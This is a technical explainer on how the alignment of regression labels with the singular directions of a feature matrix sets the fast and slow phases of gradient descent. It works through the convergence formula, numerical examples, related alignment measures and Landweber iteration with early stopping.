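# How the alignment of labels with singular directions sets the fast and slow phases of gradient descent

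## What does it mean for labels to align with singular directions?

Label alignment is the degree to which the targets of a training set lie along the patterns that a model's features express most strongly. Gradient descent trains most models by changing their weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error a little. When a linear model learns from fixed features, these steps remove error quickly along strongly expressed patterns and slowly along weak ones. Label alignment therefore determines how much of the error disappears early and how much lingers. Imani, Hu and White (2021) defined label alignment precisely in *Understanding Feature Transfer Through Representation Alignment*, while studying why features that a neural network has learned on one task often help with another. Alignment in this sense is unrelated to making AI systems follow human values.

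### Regression on fixed features

A training set has n examples, and each example comes with d numbers, its features. These may be the pixel values of an image or the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer. Stacking the examples as rows gives the representation matrix Φ, with n rows and d columns. A linear model has one weight per feature, together the vector w, and its prediction for an example is the weighted sum of that example's features. The product Φw lists all n predictions at once. (A constant feature takes the place of a separate intercept.) Linear regression looks for weights that make the squared loss small:

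‖Φw − y‖² = the sum, over all examples, of (prediction − target)²

Here y is the label vector, the list of all n targets. In a two-class problem the targets are usually +1 and −1.

We can treat the labels y as a single point in a space with one axis per example. Three houses with prices 2, 5 and 4 give the point (2, 5, 4) in three-dimensional space, and 10,000 images give one point in a space with 10,000 axes. The predictions Φw are another point in the same space, and the squared loss is the squared distance between the two points. The possible predictions form a flat subspace through the origin. Its dimension is the rank r of Φ, which never exceeds d.

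The singular value decomposition supplies natural axes for this picture. It factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

Φ = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

The right singular vectors v_i are perpendicular unit vectors with d entries, so they are directions in feature space. The left singular vectors u_i are perpendicular unit vectors with n entries, one for each training example. The singular values σ_i are positive numbers in descending order. *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* describes v₁ geometrically as the direction of the best-fit line through the origin for the n rows of the matrix, and σ₁² as the sum of the squared projections of those rows onto that line. Each later v_i gives the best fit among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

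The identity Φv_i = σ_i u_i relates the right singular vectors to the left ones. Each entry of u_i is one training example's coordinate along v_i, divided by σ_i. A left singular vector is therefore a pattern across the training examples, and its singular value measures how strongly that pattern appears in the features.

### The loss, one direction at a time

The u_i, together with enough extra perpendicular unit vectors to make n in all, form a new set of axes for the space that contains y. The coordinate of y on the i-th axis is the dot product u_i·y, and its square is the label energy of that direction. Switching to these axes preserves lengths, so the label energies add up to ‖y‖², which equals n when every target is +1 or −1.

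Now write a_i = v_i·w for the component of the weight vector along v_i. On the new axes, the predictions have coordinates σ_i a_i for i up to r and zero beyond, while the labels have coordinates u_i·y throughout. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the two points is

‖Φw − y‖² = Σ_{i ≤ r} (σ_i a_i − u_i·y)² + Σ_{i > r} (u_i·y)²

Each term of the first sum contains one unknown, a_i, which appears in no other term, so the regression in d coupled weights splits into r separate one-variable problems. The second sum contains no weights, so no choice of w reduces it. It comes from the part of the labels that lies outside the subspace of possible predictions. If r = n, the second sum is empty and the model can fit any labels.

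Term i reaches zero when a_i = (u_i·y)/σ_i. If u_i·y = 3, the necessary weight is 0.5 when σ_i = 6 and 30 when σ_i = 0.1. Fitting label energy on a weakly expressed pattern takes a large weight because the weight multiplies a small σ_i. The shortest weight vector that brings the whole first sum to zero has squared length Σ (u_i·y)²/σ_i², so a small amount of label energy where σ_i is small can dominate this length. One unit of label energy at σ = 0.1 adds as much as 3,600 units at σ = 6. Writing term i as σ_i²(a_i − (u_i·y)/σ_i)² shows that the loss is flattest where σ_i is small, so gradient descent makes slow progress there.

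### The alignment curve

Imani and colleagues call a representation aligned with a label vector when u_i·y is large mainly for the large σ_i. To turn this into a quantity, they choose a threshold τ ≥ 0 and add up the label energy of every direction whose singular value is at or above it:

Alignment(Φ, y, τ) = Σ_{i : σ_i ≥ τ} (u_i·y)²

Plotted against τ, this sum is a curve that descends in steps. At τ = 0 it includes all n directions and equals ‖y‖². Just above zero it loses the part that no weights can fit. After that, each time τ passes a singular value, it drops by the label energy of that direction. When the labels are well aligned, the curve stays near its starting height until τ is large and then falls steeply, whereas with poor alignment it loses most of its height while τ is still small. Random ±1 labels are a useful baseline because each direction then carries one unit of energy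 on average, so the height of the curve is roughly the number of singular values above τ.

The curves for two label vectors can cross, so which one is better aligned can depend on the threshold. Imani and colleagues constructed two artificial label vectors on features for 1,000 points from a dataset of CT scans. The first was the 10th singular vector, whose singular value is about 70, so its curve stays flat up to 70 and then falls to zero. The second mixed the 5th singular vector (about 115) with a smaller amount of the 50th (about 30), so its curve has a small drop at 30 and a large one at 115.

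Scale needs some care. Multiply every feature by ten and every singular value grows tenfold, which slides the whole curve to the right although the labels and the shape of the data are the same as before. Imani and colleagues therefore scale each example's feature vector to length at most one before they compare representations. If every length is exactly one, the squared singular values add up to n. Two representations of the same examples then have the same total to distribute, and only the distribution differs. (The CT features in the example above must be on a larger scale, since 1,000 unit-length examples cannot produce a singular value above about 32.)

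### Separable classes, poorly aligned labels

Alignment is different from linear separability, which means that a flat boundary can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. An example from the same paper shows the difference. It has 1,000 points on a unit circle, half at angles around π/4 and half around −3π/4, so they form two clusters on opposite sides of the centre. The first principal direction, v₁, runs through both clusters, and v₂ is perpendicular to v₁. The paper gives the singular values as σ₁ = 9.58 and σ₂ = 2.84. Their squares sum to about 100, which would be right for 100 points rather than 1,000, but the example depends only on their ratio, roughly 3.4 to 1.

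One labeling gives each cluster its own class. The other splits both clusters along the line through their centres, so that each class contains half of each cluster. A straight line separates the classes perfectly in both cases, but the label energy is mostly on u₁ for the first labeling and mostly on u₂ for the second.

If the angles are normally distributed around the two centres, with the standard deviation of about 17 degrees implied by the ratio of singular values, the first labeling has more than 99% of its energy on u₁. The second has about 65% on u₂ and almost none on u₁. No weights can fit the remaining 35%, because two features provide only two directions. The best-fitting weight vector is about 2.7 times as long for the second labeling as for the first, even though it accounts for less of the labels. For any threshold between the two singular values, alignment is nearly complete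 for the first labeling and nearly zero for the second.

That 35% is unreachable even though the classes are perfectly separable. Separability depends only on the sign of each prediction, while the squared loss also penalises predictions of 0.2 or 1.7 where the target is 1.

The expressive power of a representation, meaning the range of labels it can fit, depends only on which singular values are nonzero. Alignment also depends on how large they are, so a representation that can fit any labels may still be badly aligned. Imani and colleagues found such a case with 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. They used radial basis functions to describe each image by its closeness to each of the 1,000 training images. The exact least-squares solution on these features had zero squared error and classified every training image correctly. But the alignment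 was low, and gradient descent still had a high training error when the experiment ended.

A feature that is irrelevant to the labels can still take the top singular direction if it varies widely enough. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) drew 300 points per class from two elongated clouds whose centres lie 0.2 apart on the first axis, with a variance of 0.01 on that axis and 10 on the second. The second axis has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about them. It has the top singular value, about 77, but almost no label energy. The first axis, which is informative, has a singular value of about 3.5 and carries half of the label energy. The paper describes the classes as separable in principle, which is a slight overstatement because the best boundary gets about 84% of points right at these settings. Changing the width of the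 second axis can change where the informative axis falls in the spectrum without affecting how accurately the best boundary separates the classes.

### The same quantities in kernel terms

Much of the literature works with the n by n kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ instead of Φ. Its entry for examples j and k is the inner product of their feature vectors, which measures how similar the two examples are in the model's features. Substituting the singular value decomposition gives K u_i = σ_i² u_i, so the eigenvectors of K are the left singular vectors of Φ, and its eigenvalues are λ_i = σ_i². Label energies are the same in both formulations, but the eigenvalues of K are more widely spaced than the singular values of Φ. For example, the circle's ratio of 3.4 between singular values becomes a ratio of about 11 between eigenvalues. Some authors, including Chou and colleagues, store examples as columns and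 write the same matrix as ΦᵀΦ.

The kernel form is useful when the list of features is infinite or too long to handle, because it uses only inner products between feature vectors. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used it to project labels onto the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix that describes a very wide network.

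Several other measures of alignment are summaries of the same label energies. An older one, kernel-target alignment, is a single number:

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), where yᵀKy = Σ λ_i (u_i·y)²

and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The numerator is a total of label energies weighted by eigenvalue, so the number is high when energy sits at the top of the spectrum. It cannot recover the shape of the curve. With the singular values of the CT example, labels entirely at σ = 70 get the same score as labels of equal length with 32% of their energy at 115 and 68% at 30.

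*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) found that this score correlates poorly with a kernel's performance unless one first centres the kernel, which amounts to subtracting the average feature vector from every example. An ideal case shows why. With two equally large classes, adding 1 to every entry of the perfect kernel yyᵀ leaves the classes as distinct as before but lowers the uncentred score from 1 to 0.71. Centring removes the constant and restores the score to 1.

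Other definitions use the order of the σ_i but ignore their values. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) defines "task-model alignment" as the share of the target function's power in the top ρ eigenfunctions of the kernel, as a function of ρ. This is closely related to the alignment curve, but it uses the whole distribution of inputs instead of one training sample. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (Imani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) strictly defines a dataset as having label alignment of rank k if all the label energy that weights can fit lies on the first k directions, with k far below the rank of Φ. Real data satisfy this only approximately, so the paper also reports the smallest k for which the part of the fittable label vector outside the first k directions has less than a tenth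 of the vector's length, or 1% of its energy. This k is below ten in seven of the paper's ten datasets.

### Alignment between layers

A separate line of research uses "alignment" for a relation between the singular vectors of a network's weight matrices. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied networks that multiply their input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinear step in between. They proved that on linearly separable data, with losses such as the logistic loss, training drives each rescaled matrix towards rank one and aligns the top left singular vector of each layer with the top right singular vector of the next. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended the definition to networks with several outputs, calling such a network aligned if its layers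 have decompositions W_i = U_iΣ_iV_iᵀ in which U_i = V_{i+1} for each neighbouring pair.

Layer alignment compares a model's weight matrices with one another, so it doesn't involve the label vector and can't occur in a model with a single layer of weights. For label alignment, we compare a representation Φ with the targets y, which we can do before the linear model's first training step.

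## Why does gradient descent have a fast phase and then a slow one?

When gradient descent trains a linear model on fixed features, it shrinks the error along each left singular vector by a constant factor per step. This factor depends on the step size and the square of the singular value, so the error can vanish within a few steps along directions with large singular values but last for hundreds along those with small ones. The loss is the sum of these errors, so it falls steeply at first and flattens once only the directions with small singular values still contribute.

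### What one step does to the error

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the squared loss, the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηΦᵀ(Φw_t − y)

where w_t is the weight vector after t steps and η is the step size, or learning rate. (The gradient of ‖Φw − y‖² has a further factor of 2, which η absorbs here.) Write z_t = Φw_t − y for the residual, the vector of differences between predictions and labels. Multiplying the update by Φ and subtracting y from both sides gives

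z_{t+1} = z_t − ηΦΦᵀz_t = (I − ηK)z_t

Since K is symmetric and K u_i = σ_i² u_i, taking the dot product with u_i gives

u_i·z_{t+1} = (1 − ησ_i²)(u_i·z_t)

The error along u_i depends only on its own previous value, so the directions never interact. If training starts from zero weights, the first residual is −y, and after t steps the error along u_i is −(1 − ησ_i²)^t (u_i·y). Squaring these errors and adding them up gives the loss:

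‖Φw_t − y‖² = Σ_{i ≤ r} (1 − ησ_i²)^(2t) (u_i·y)² + Σ_{i > r} (u_i·y)²

The sum over i ≤ r is the part of the loss that the weights can remove. Each direction in this sum starts with its label energy and loses a constant fraction of what is left at every step. The sum over i > r stays constant because the weights cannot reach it.

The singular value enters squared because it scales both the weight update and the weight's effect on the prediction. Along v_i, the update changes the weight component a_i by −ησ_i times the current error. The prediction along u_i is σ_i a_i, so it changes by −ησ_i² times that error. If one pattern is half as strong as another, its error starts to shrink at about a quarter of the rate.

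Arora and colleagues proved the formula in kernel form the same way, writing the residual after t steps as −(I − ηK)^t y. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2022), the journal version of their paper on feature transfer, states it for a representation matrix Φ. Its proof tracks the weights as they approach the least-squares solution, so it assumes that Φ has full rank, which the residual argument does not require.

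### Time constants and starting points

When ησ_i² is small, (1 − ησ_i²)^t is close to exp(−ησ_i² t). The error along u_i then falls to about 37% of its starting value in 1/(ησ_i²) steps, which is the time constant of that direction. The loss along u_i is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls to 37% in half that time. A direction with a tenth of the singular value takes a hundred times as long.

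Many papers use gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, where the exponential is exact. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, find that each error component decays as exp(−λ_i t/τ), where λ_i is the eigenvalue and τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. They estimate that minimising the training error takes time of order τ/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This estimate suits their setting because random noise puts some label energy on every direction. If the labels have no energy along the weakest direction, a model that starts from zero weights has nothing to fit there, and a larger eigenvalue sets the total time.

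The same law appears in recent work with other conventions. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, restates a result of Litman and Guo that the learned fraction of direction j at time t is 1 − exp(−tσ_j²/n). The exponent is divided by n because the loss is averaged over the n examples, which slows every direction by the same factor. *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models* (2025) applies the law to models built from sines and cosines, late in training, when their kernel has almost stopped changing.

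Starting from different weights changes how much error each direction begins with, but not the rate at which that error shrinks. The initial error along u_i becomes σ_i a_i(0) − u_i·y, and each step still multiplies it by 1 − ησ_i². If the initial weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, they add an average of 0.01σ_i² to the squared error along u_i, which is 0.36 for σ_i = 6 and 0.01 for σ_i = 1. Random weights therefore add the most error where gradient descent removes it fastest. The slow phase is shorter only if the initial weights are already close to the right values along the weak directions.

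When the singular value is zero, the factor is exactly 1, so the weight component never changes from its initial value. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. Weight components in this subspace don't affect the training loss, but a new example may have a component there, so the initial weights can permanently affect predictions on new data.

### Two directions, worked through

Imani and colleagues illustrate the two phases with a pair of directions whose singular values are 6 and 1. Let the step size be 0.02 and the total label energy 1, all of it fittable. The error factors are then

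- 1 − 0.02 × 36 = 0.28 for σ = 6, so each step multiplies that part of the loss by 0.28² = 0.0784;
- 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98 for σ = 1, so each step multiplies that part of the loss by 0.98² = 0.9604.

One step removes 92% of the loss along the strong direction and 4% along the weak one. The table gives the total loss for two label vectors, one with 90% of its energy on the strong direction and the other with its energy split equally between the two directions.

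| Steps | Loss with energy 0.9 / 0.1 | Loss with energy 0.5 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.334 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.149 |
| 57 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 97 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

After three steps, the strong direction contributes less than 0.0005 to either loss, and the fast phase is over. Both losses then shrink by 4% per step, so their curves become parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The second loss stays about five times as high as the first. Alignment determines how much loss is left when the slow phase begins, but it doesn't change the final rate.

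The better-aligned labels reach a loss of 1% at step 57 and the others at step 97. The gap of 40 steps is the time the loss in the weak direction takes to shrink fivefold, ln 5/0.0404, where 0.0404 is −ln 0.9604. Good alignment saves a larger share of the training time when a rough fit is enough. A loss of 15% takes 2 steps with the better-aligned labels, because the fast phase alone reaches it, and 30 with the others. For a loss of one millionth, the counts are 285 and 325.

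Gradient descent reduces the energy along the strong and weak directions at the same time, and the two phases appear only in the total. The energy along the weak direction falls by 4% per step from the start and is down 11% by step 3. During the fast phase, the much larger drop along the strong direction hides this progress.

### How far the weights have to move

To fit direction i completely, the weight component a_i must grow from zero to (u_i·y)/σ_i. After t steps it has covered the fraction 1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^t of that distance.

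With the 0.9/0.1 split, the strong direction needs a weight of √0.9/6 = 0.16 and the weak one needs √0.1/1 = 0.32, so removing the last tenth of the loss takes twice as much weight as removing the first nine tenths. With the even split, the weights are 0.12 and 0.71, so the weak direction needs six times as much weight as the strong one. The complete solution has length 0.35 in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

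At the end of the fast phase, after three steps, the weight vectors in the two cases have lengths of only 0.16 and 0.12. Nearly all the growth along the weak direction comes later. Imani and colleagues describe the slow phase as a long period in which the weights grow a lot while the loss falls a little. This growth is one reason why stopping early can lower the error on new data.

### What happens with larger steps

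Increasing the step size η shortens the slow phase by speeding up the weak directions, but the strongest direction limits how large η can be. At η = 1/σ_max², where σ_max is the largest singular value, the factor multiplying the error in that direction is zero, so a single step fits it exactly. Above that value the factor is negative, so the prediction overshoots the label and the error changes sign at every step. The error still shrinks until η reaches 2/σ_max², where the factor is −1 and the error oscillates without shrinking. Beyond that, the error grows without limit.

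In the two-direction example, overshooting begins at η = 1/36 ≈ 0.028 and divergence at 2/36 ≈ 0.056. Just before divergence, the strong direction becomes the slower of the two. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article about gradient descent and its variants, derives the step size that gives the best rate for the slowest direction:

η = 2/(σ_max² + σ_min²)

Here σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value. At this step size, the errors along the strongest and weakest directions shrink equally fast. In the example, the step size is 2/37 ≈ 0.054, and each step multiplies these errors by −35/37 and +35/37. The loss therefore shrinks by 10.5% per step however the labels' energy is divided between the two directions, so alignment no longer matters and there is no separate fast phase. The loss reaches 1% of its initial value after 42 steps for both label vectors, compared with 57 and 97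 at η = 0.02.

That result depends on there being only two directions. If there is a third with σ² = 18.5, halfway between 36 and 1, a step size of 2/37 fits it in a single step, while the directions at the top and bottom of the spectrum are equally slow. The best step size is also less than 3% below the point at which training diverges, so overestimating it slightly makes the error grow.

*On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi, 2022) studies step sizes between the best one and the divergence point. In this range the strongest direction is the slowest, which reverses the usual order and changes where the remaining error lies when training stops. In the even-split example with η = 0.055, the strong direction has the factor −0.98 and the weak one 0.945. The loss reaches 1% at step 97, as it does with η = 0.02, but almost all of the remaining error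 is on the strong direction. Removing that error would take only a small change in the weights, so the weight vector is 0.017 away from the exact solution, compared with 0.10 for η = 0.02.

Two models can therefore have the same training loss and quite different weights. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (2020) had already constructed a linear regression with two weights in which a large step size followed by a small one gives a better model than the small one throughout, even at equal training loss. Beugnot and colleagues extended the argument to kernel methods. They proved that, for models stopped at the same training loss, the large-step model's error on a separate measure of quality is at most 34 κ_U/κ_T times the small-step model's. The condition number κ_T is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the training loss,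 and κ_U is the same ratio for the measure of quality. The constant 34 makes the bound loose. If the quality measure is squared distance from the exact weights, κ_U is 1 and the bound for the example is 34/36, while the actual ratio is about 1/35.

In the rest of this section, we assume a step size of at most 1/σ_max², so the error along stronger directions always shrinks at least as fast as the error along weaker ones.

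### A guarantee from the alignment curve

The alignment curve gives the label energy on directions whose singular values are at least τ. Imani and colleagues used it to bound training time. If the energy at or above τ is δ, then gradient descent from zero weights lowers the loss by 0.9δ within on the order of 1/(ητ²) steps.

The proof uses only the convergence formula. After t steps, the loss has fallen by

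Σ_{i ≤ r} [1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^(2t)] (u_i·y)²

Every term is at least zero, so leaving out the directions below τ can only make the sum smaller. For the directions that remain, the factor 1 − ησ_i² is at most 1 − ητ², and (1 − ητ²)^(2t) is at most exp(−2ητ²t). The loss has therefore fallen by at least

δ[1 − exp(−2ητ²t)]

This is 0.9δ or more once t reaches ln(10)/(2ητ²), or about 1.15/(ητ²). Removing 99% of the energy takes at most twice as long.

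At the largest step size allowed here, η = 1/σ_max², the bound becomes 1.15(σ_max/τ)² steps. Gradient descent therefore removes 90% of the label energy on directions at least a tenth as strong as the top one within about 115 steps. For directions at least a hundredth as strong, the bound is about 11,500 steps.

Each threshold gives a different guarantee, which can be very loose if the threshold is badly chosen. In the 0.9/0.1 example with η = 0.02, setting τ = 6 gives δ = 0.9 and guarantees that the loss falls by 0.81 within two steps. Setting τ = 1 gives δ = 1 and guarantees a fall of 0.9 only after 58 steps, although the loss falls that far in two. The second guarantee is loose because it is calculated as if all the label energy were on the weakest direction.

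A similar argument gives an upper bound on the speed. Directions with singular values below τ have factors larger than 1 − ητ², so after t steps at least the fraction (1 − ητ²)^(2t) of their energy remains, however well the labels align with other directions. Imani and colleagues credit Oymak and co-authors with using such a cutoff earlier, in a bound on test error.

### When the two phases are visible

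A training curve with two distinct phases requires a gap in the singular values and label energy on both sides of it. The gap must be fairly wide. With small steps, for the fast phase to remove 99% of the energy above the gap while leaving at least 90% of the energy below it, the eigenvalues just above and below the gap must differ by a factor of about 44, and the singular values by about 6.6.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, found a related dependence in linear networks with two layers of weights. They found that training has two phases when one eigenvalue is large and the rest are equal, but no later phase when all the eigenvalues are equal. In a single-layer model with equal singular values, all directions share one rate, so the fittable loss shrinks by the same fraction at every step.

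Many spectra decline gradually instead of having a gap. The loss is then a sum of many exponentials with different time constants, so there is no clear boundary between the fast and slow phases. One large term can still stand out at the start. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) describes a loss that is dominated early by a well-aligned top direction and then declines as a power law.

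A gap doesn't produce two phases either unless there is label energy on both sides of it. Training ends with the fast phase if all the label energy is above the gap, and is slow from the first step if all of it is below. The elongated clouds of Chou and colleagues are close to the slow case. Their widest axis (σ about 77) has almost no label energy, but it limits the step size. At η = 1/77², the informative axis (σ about 3.5) has a time constant of about 480 steps. Removing the widest axis from the features would allow a step size large enough to fit the informative axis almost immediately.

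The loss can also flatten at the end of training because some label energy lies outside the subspace of possible predictions. The loss then settles at the amount of that energy, and more steps don't lower it further. During a slow phase, the loss keeps falling and the weights keep growing. The two cases can look alike over a short stretch of training, but comparing the current loss with that of the exact least-squares solution distinguishes them.

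### Labels whose learning curves cross

The convergence formula also lets us compare two label vectors of equal length on the same features. If one vector's alignment curve is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, its loss is at least as low at every step. This is because (1 − ησ²)^(2t) never increases as σ grows, so moving label energy from a weaker direction to a stronger one never raises the loss. One curve lies on or above another exactly when such moves can turn the lower curve into the higher one.

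Canatar and colleagues give a similar rule for the amount of data instead of the number of steps. If one target function has more cumulative power than another at every mode of the kernel, the model learns the first from fewer examples.

When two alignment curves cross, which label vector is better can depend on how long training lasts. Imani and colleagues tested this by training a linear model on each of their two artificial label vectors for the CT data. One was the 10th singular vector (σ about 70), and the other was a mixture of the 5th (σ about 115) with a little of the 50th (σ about 30).

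The loss for the mixed labels fell faster at first because most of their energy was on the strongest of the three directions. Once the model had fitted that part, their loss fell at the slower rate of the 50th direction. The loss for the 10th singular vector fell at a constant rate throughout, so it was higher than the mixed labels' loss early on but lower by the end.

The formula accounts for both the order and the crossing. The squared singular values for the 5th, 10th and 50th directions are about 13,200, 4,900 and 900. With small steps, the error along the 5th direction therefore shrinks 2.7 times as fast as the error along the 10th, which shrinks 5.4 times as fast as the error along the 50th. Where the curves cross depends on the mixture. If a fifth of the mixed labels' energy were on the 50th direction, the curves would cross when both losses had fallen to about 14% of their starting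 value. The mixed labels would therefore seem easier to fit if training stopped before the crossing, and harder if it continued past it.

The formula is exact for a linear model, so the experiment illustrates it more than tests it. Imani and colleagues chose the label vectors to make the effect clear, so their results don't show how often the curves of real labels cross.

### Why a single score is not enough

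The numerator of kernel-target alignment, yᵀKy = Σ λ_i (u_i·y)², combines the label energies into a single score. Chou and colleagues showed that when a linear model starts from zero weights and trains by gradient flow on the squared loss, the loss initially falls at a rate proportional to this score.

The convergence formula gives the same result for small steps. During the first step the loss falls by

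2η yᵀKy − η² yᵀK²y

and when η is small, the term with η² is negligible. The score therefore fixes the initial slope of the learning curve. It doesn't fix anything after that, because the directions with large eigenvalues soon stop contributing, and the score contains no information about what remains.

Consider features with eigenvalues 36, 18.5 and 1, and two label vectors with energy 1. The first has all its energy on the eigenvalue 18.5, and the second has half on 36 and half on 1. Both scores are 18.5. With η = 0.001, the losses after one step are 0.9633 and 0.9636, so the two curves start out almost together. Over a longer run they separate widely. With η = 0.02, the losses after five steps are

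- 0.63^10 ≈ 0.01 for the labels on the middle direction;
- 0.5 × 0.28^10 + 0.5 × 0.98^10 ≈ 0.41 for the labels divided between the top and the bottom.

For a given score and a given label length, the loss is always lowest when all the energy sits at one eigenvalue. This follows from the shape of (1 − ηλ)^(2t), which is a convex function of λ. The average of its values at several eigenvalues is never below its value at the average eigenvalue, which is yᵀKy/‖y‖². The score thus gives a best case for the whole learning curve:

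loss after t steps ≥ ‖y‖² (1 − η yᵀKy/‖y‖²)^(2t)

In the example, this best case is 0.01 after five steps for both label vectors. The loss reaches it with the concentrated labels but is about 40 times as high with the divided ones.

Chou and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the labels are concentrated on directions with large eigenvalues. This inference is reliable only when the score is close to its maximum, which is the top eigenvalue times ‖y‖². For example, if the top eigenvalue is 36 and ‖y‖ = 1, at most about 10% of the labels' energy can lie on directions with eigenvalues of 1 or less when the score is 32.4, but up to half can when the score is 18.5.

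Comparing representations by this score requires further care. Chou and colleagues use a centred and normalised version, whose numerator matches yᵀKy when the features and the labels each average to zero. Normalising removes the overall scale of the features, which affects the raw slope. Doubling every feature leaves the normalised score unchanged but makes the initial slope four times as steep at a fixed step size. It also cuts the largest stable step size to a quarter, so a model trained at a fixed fraction of that limit learns at the same speed as before.

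## How was this picture worked out before modern neural networks?

*An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind* (Landweber, 1951) applied what amounts to gradient descent on least squares to the flow of a fluid around elongated bodies. Mathematicians studying such equations later worked out when to stop the iteration if the data contain errors. Similar analyses followed for linear networks around 1990 and for kernel methods after 2000.

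### Landweber's iteration and its filter factors

In an inverse problem, we try to recover a cause from measurements of its blurred effects. A gravity survey, for example, measures the pull of gravity along the surface to find out how mass is distributed underground. On a computer this becomes Φw = y, where w lists the unknown masses, y lists the measurements and Φ describes how the masses produce the measurements. Hansen, in *Lectures on Linear Inverse Problems*, explains that the blurring damps rapid oscillations in w more than slow ones. The singular values of Φ therefore decline gradually towards zero, and the directions with the smallest singular values oscillate most.

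Landweber's iteration is the gradient descent update for the squared loss, with a step size η below 2/σ₁². Starting from zero weights, it produces

w_t = Σ f_i (u_i·y)/σ_i v_i, where f_i = 1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^t

The filter factor f_i is the fraction of the exact solution's component along direction i that the iteration has built up after t steps. Other methods have filter factors too. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty μ‖w‖² to the loss, has f_i = σ_i²/(σ_i² + μ), and it has roughly the same effect as stopping gradient descent after 1/(ημ) steps.

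### Why the reconstruction improves and then worsens

Measurements contain errors, and the exact solution divides the error on direction i by σ_i. Hansen gives a small example with two unknowns, whose true values are (1, 1), and three measurements with errors of at most 0.03. The two columns of the matrix are almost parallel, so its singular values are about 2.41 and 0.0022. The least-squares solution is (7.01, −8.40), which fits the measurements closely but is far from the true values.

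With η = 1/σ₁², Landweber's iteration reaches (1.17, 0.75) after one step. This step shrinks the residual's length from 3.35 to 0.032 and leaves the weights 0.30 away from their true values. All the remaining steps together reduce the residual only to 0.022, but the error in the weights doubles after about 34,000 steps and ends up above 11.

The iteration first approaches the true solution and then slowly converges to the least-squares one, a behaviour Hansen calls semi-convergence. Early stopping works because the filter factors f_i damp the noise in directions with small singular values. When η is at most 1/σ₁², f_i is at most the smaller of 1 and ησ_i²t, so f_i/σ_i is at most √(ηt). After t steps, measurement errors e can therefore have moved the weights by at most √(ηt)‖e‖, however small the singular values are.

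### The discrete Picard condition

Stopping early also cuts off any signal along the weak directions. Little of it is lost when the data satisfy Hansen's discrete Picard condition of 1990, which requires the projections |u_i·y| of the error-free data to decay to zero faster, on average, than the singular values σ_i. The condition applies only to singular values above the level at which rounding errors flatten the spectrum. It is the finite-dimensional version of an older requirement for integral equations, that Σ (u_i·y)²/σ_i², the squared length of the shortest exact solution, be finite.

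The table shows invented labels that pass the condition, labels that fail it, and the passing labels with an error of +0.1 or −0.1 added along each direction. Each ratio is |u_i·y|/σ_i, the size of the weight needed along that direction.

| σ_i | Passing: projection | Ratio | Failing: projection | Ratio | Passing with noise: projection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
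| 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.106 | 1.06 |

The Picard condition is stricter than a requirement that most of the label energy lie in the top singular directions. The failing labels have 96% of their energy in the first two directions, so they would count as well aligned by most measures. But their projections fall more slowly than the singular values, so the ratio of projection to singular value rises, and the exact solution has length 7.3, compared with 1.2 for the passing labels.

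With noise added, even the labels that passed the test fail it, because random errors are about the same size along every singular direction. The labels' projections level off near 0.1 while the singular values keep falling, and the last weight comes out 18 times too large. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 on these noisy labels shows semi-convergence. The distance from the true weights falls from 0.54 after one step to 0.34 after 10 and 0.16 after 100, then rises to 0.28 after 1,000 and 0.70 after 10,000.

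An equation can also lack a solution of finite size when its data contain no noise. Hansen describes an example, due to Ursell, in which the function to be matched is the constant 1. Approximate solutions can match it as closely as we like, but their size grows without limit as the match improves.

### The corner of the L-curve

The training loss falls throughout, so we can't tell from it when the weights start to get worse. If we know the size of the measurement errors, we can stop as soon as the residual is no larger than those errors, a rule called the discrepancy principle. In the noisy example, this rule stops at step 62, where the distance from the true weights is 0.18. The smallest distance over the whole run is 0.16, at about step 110.

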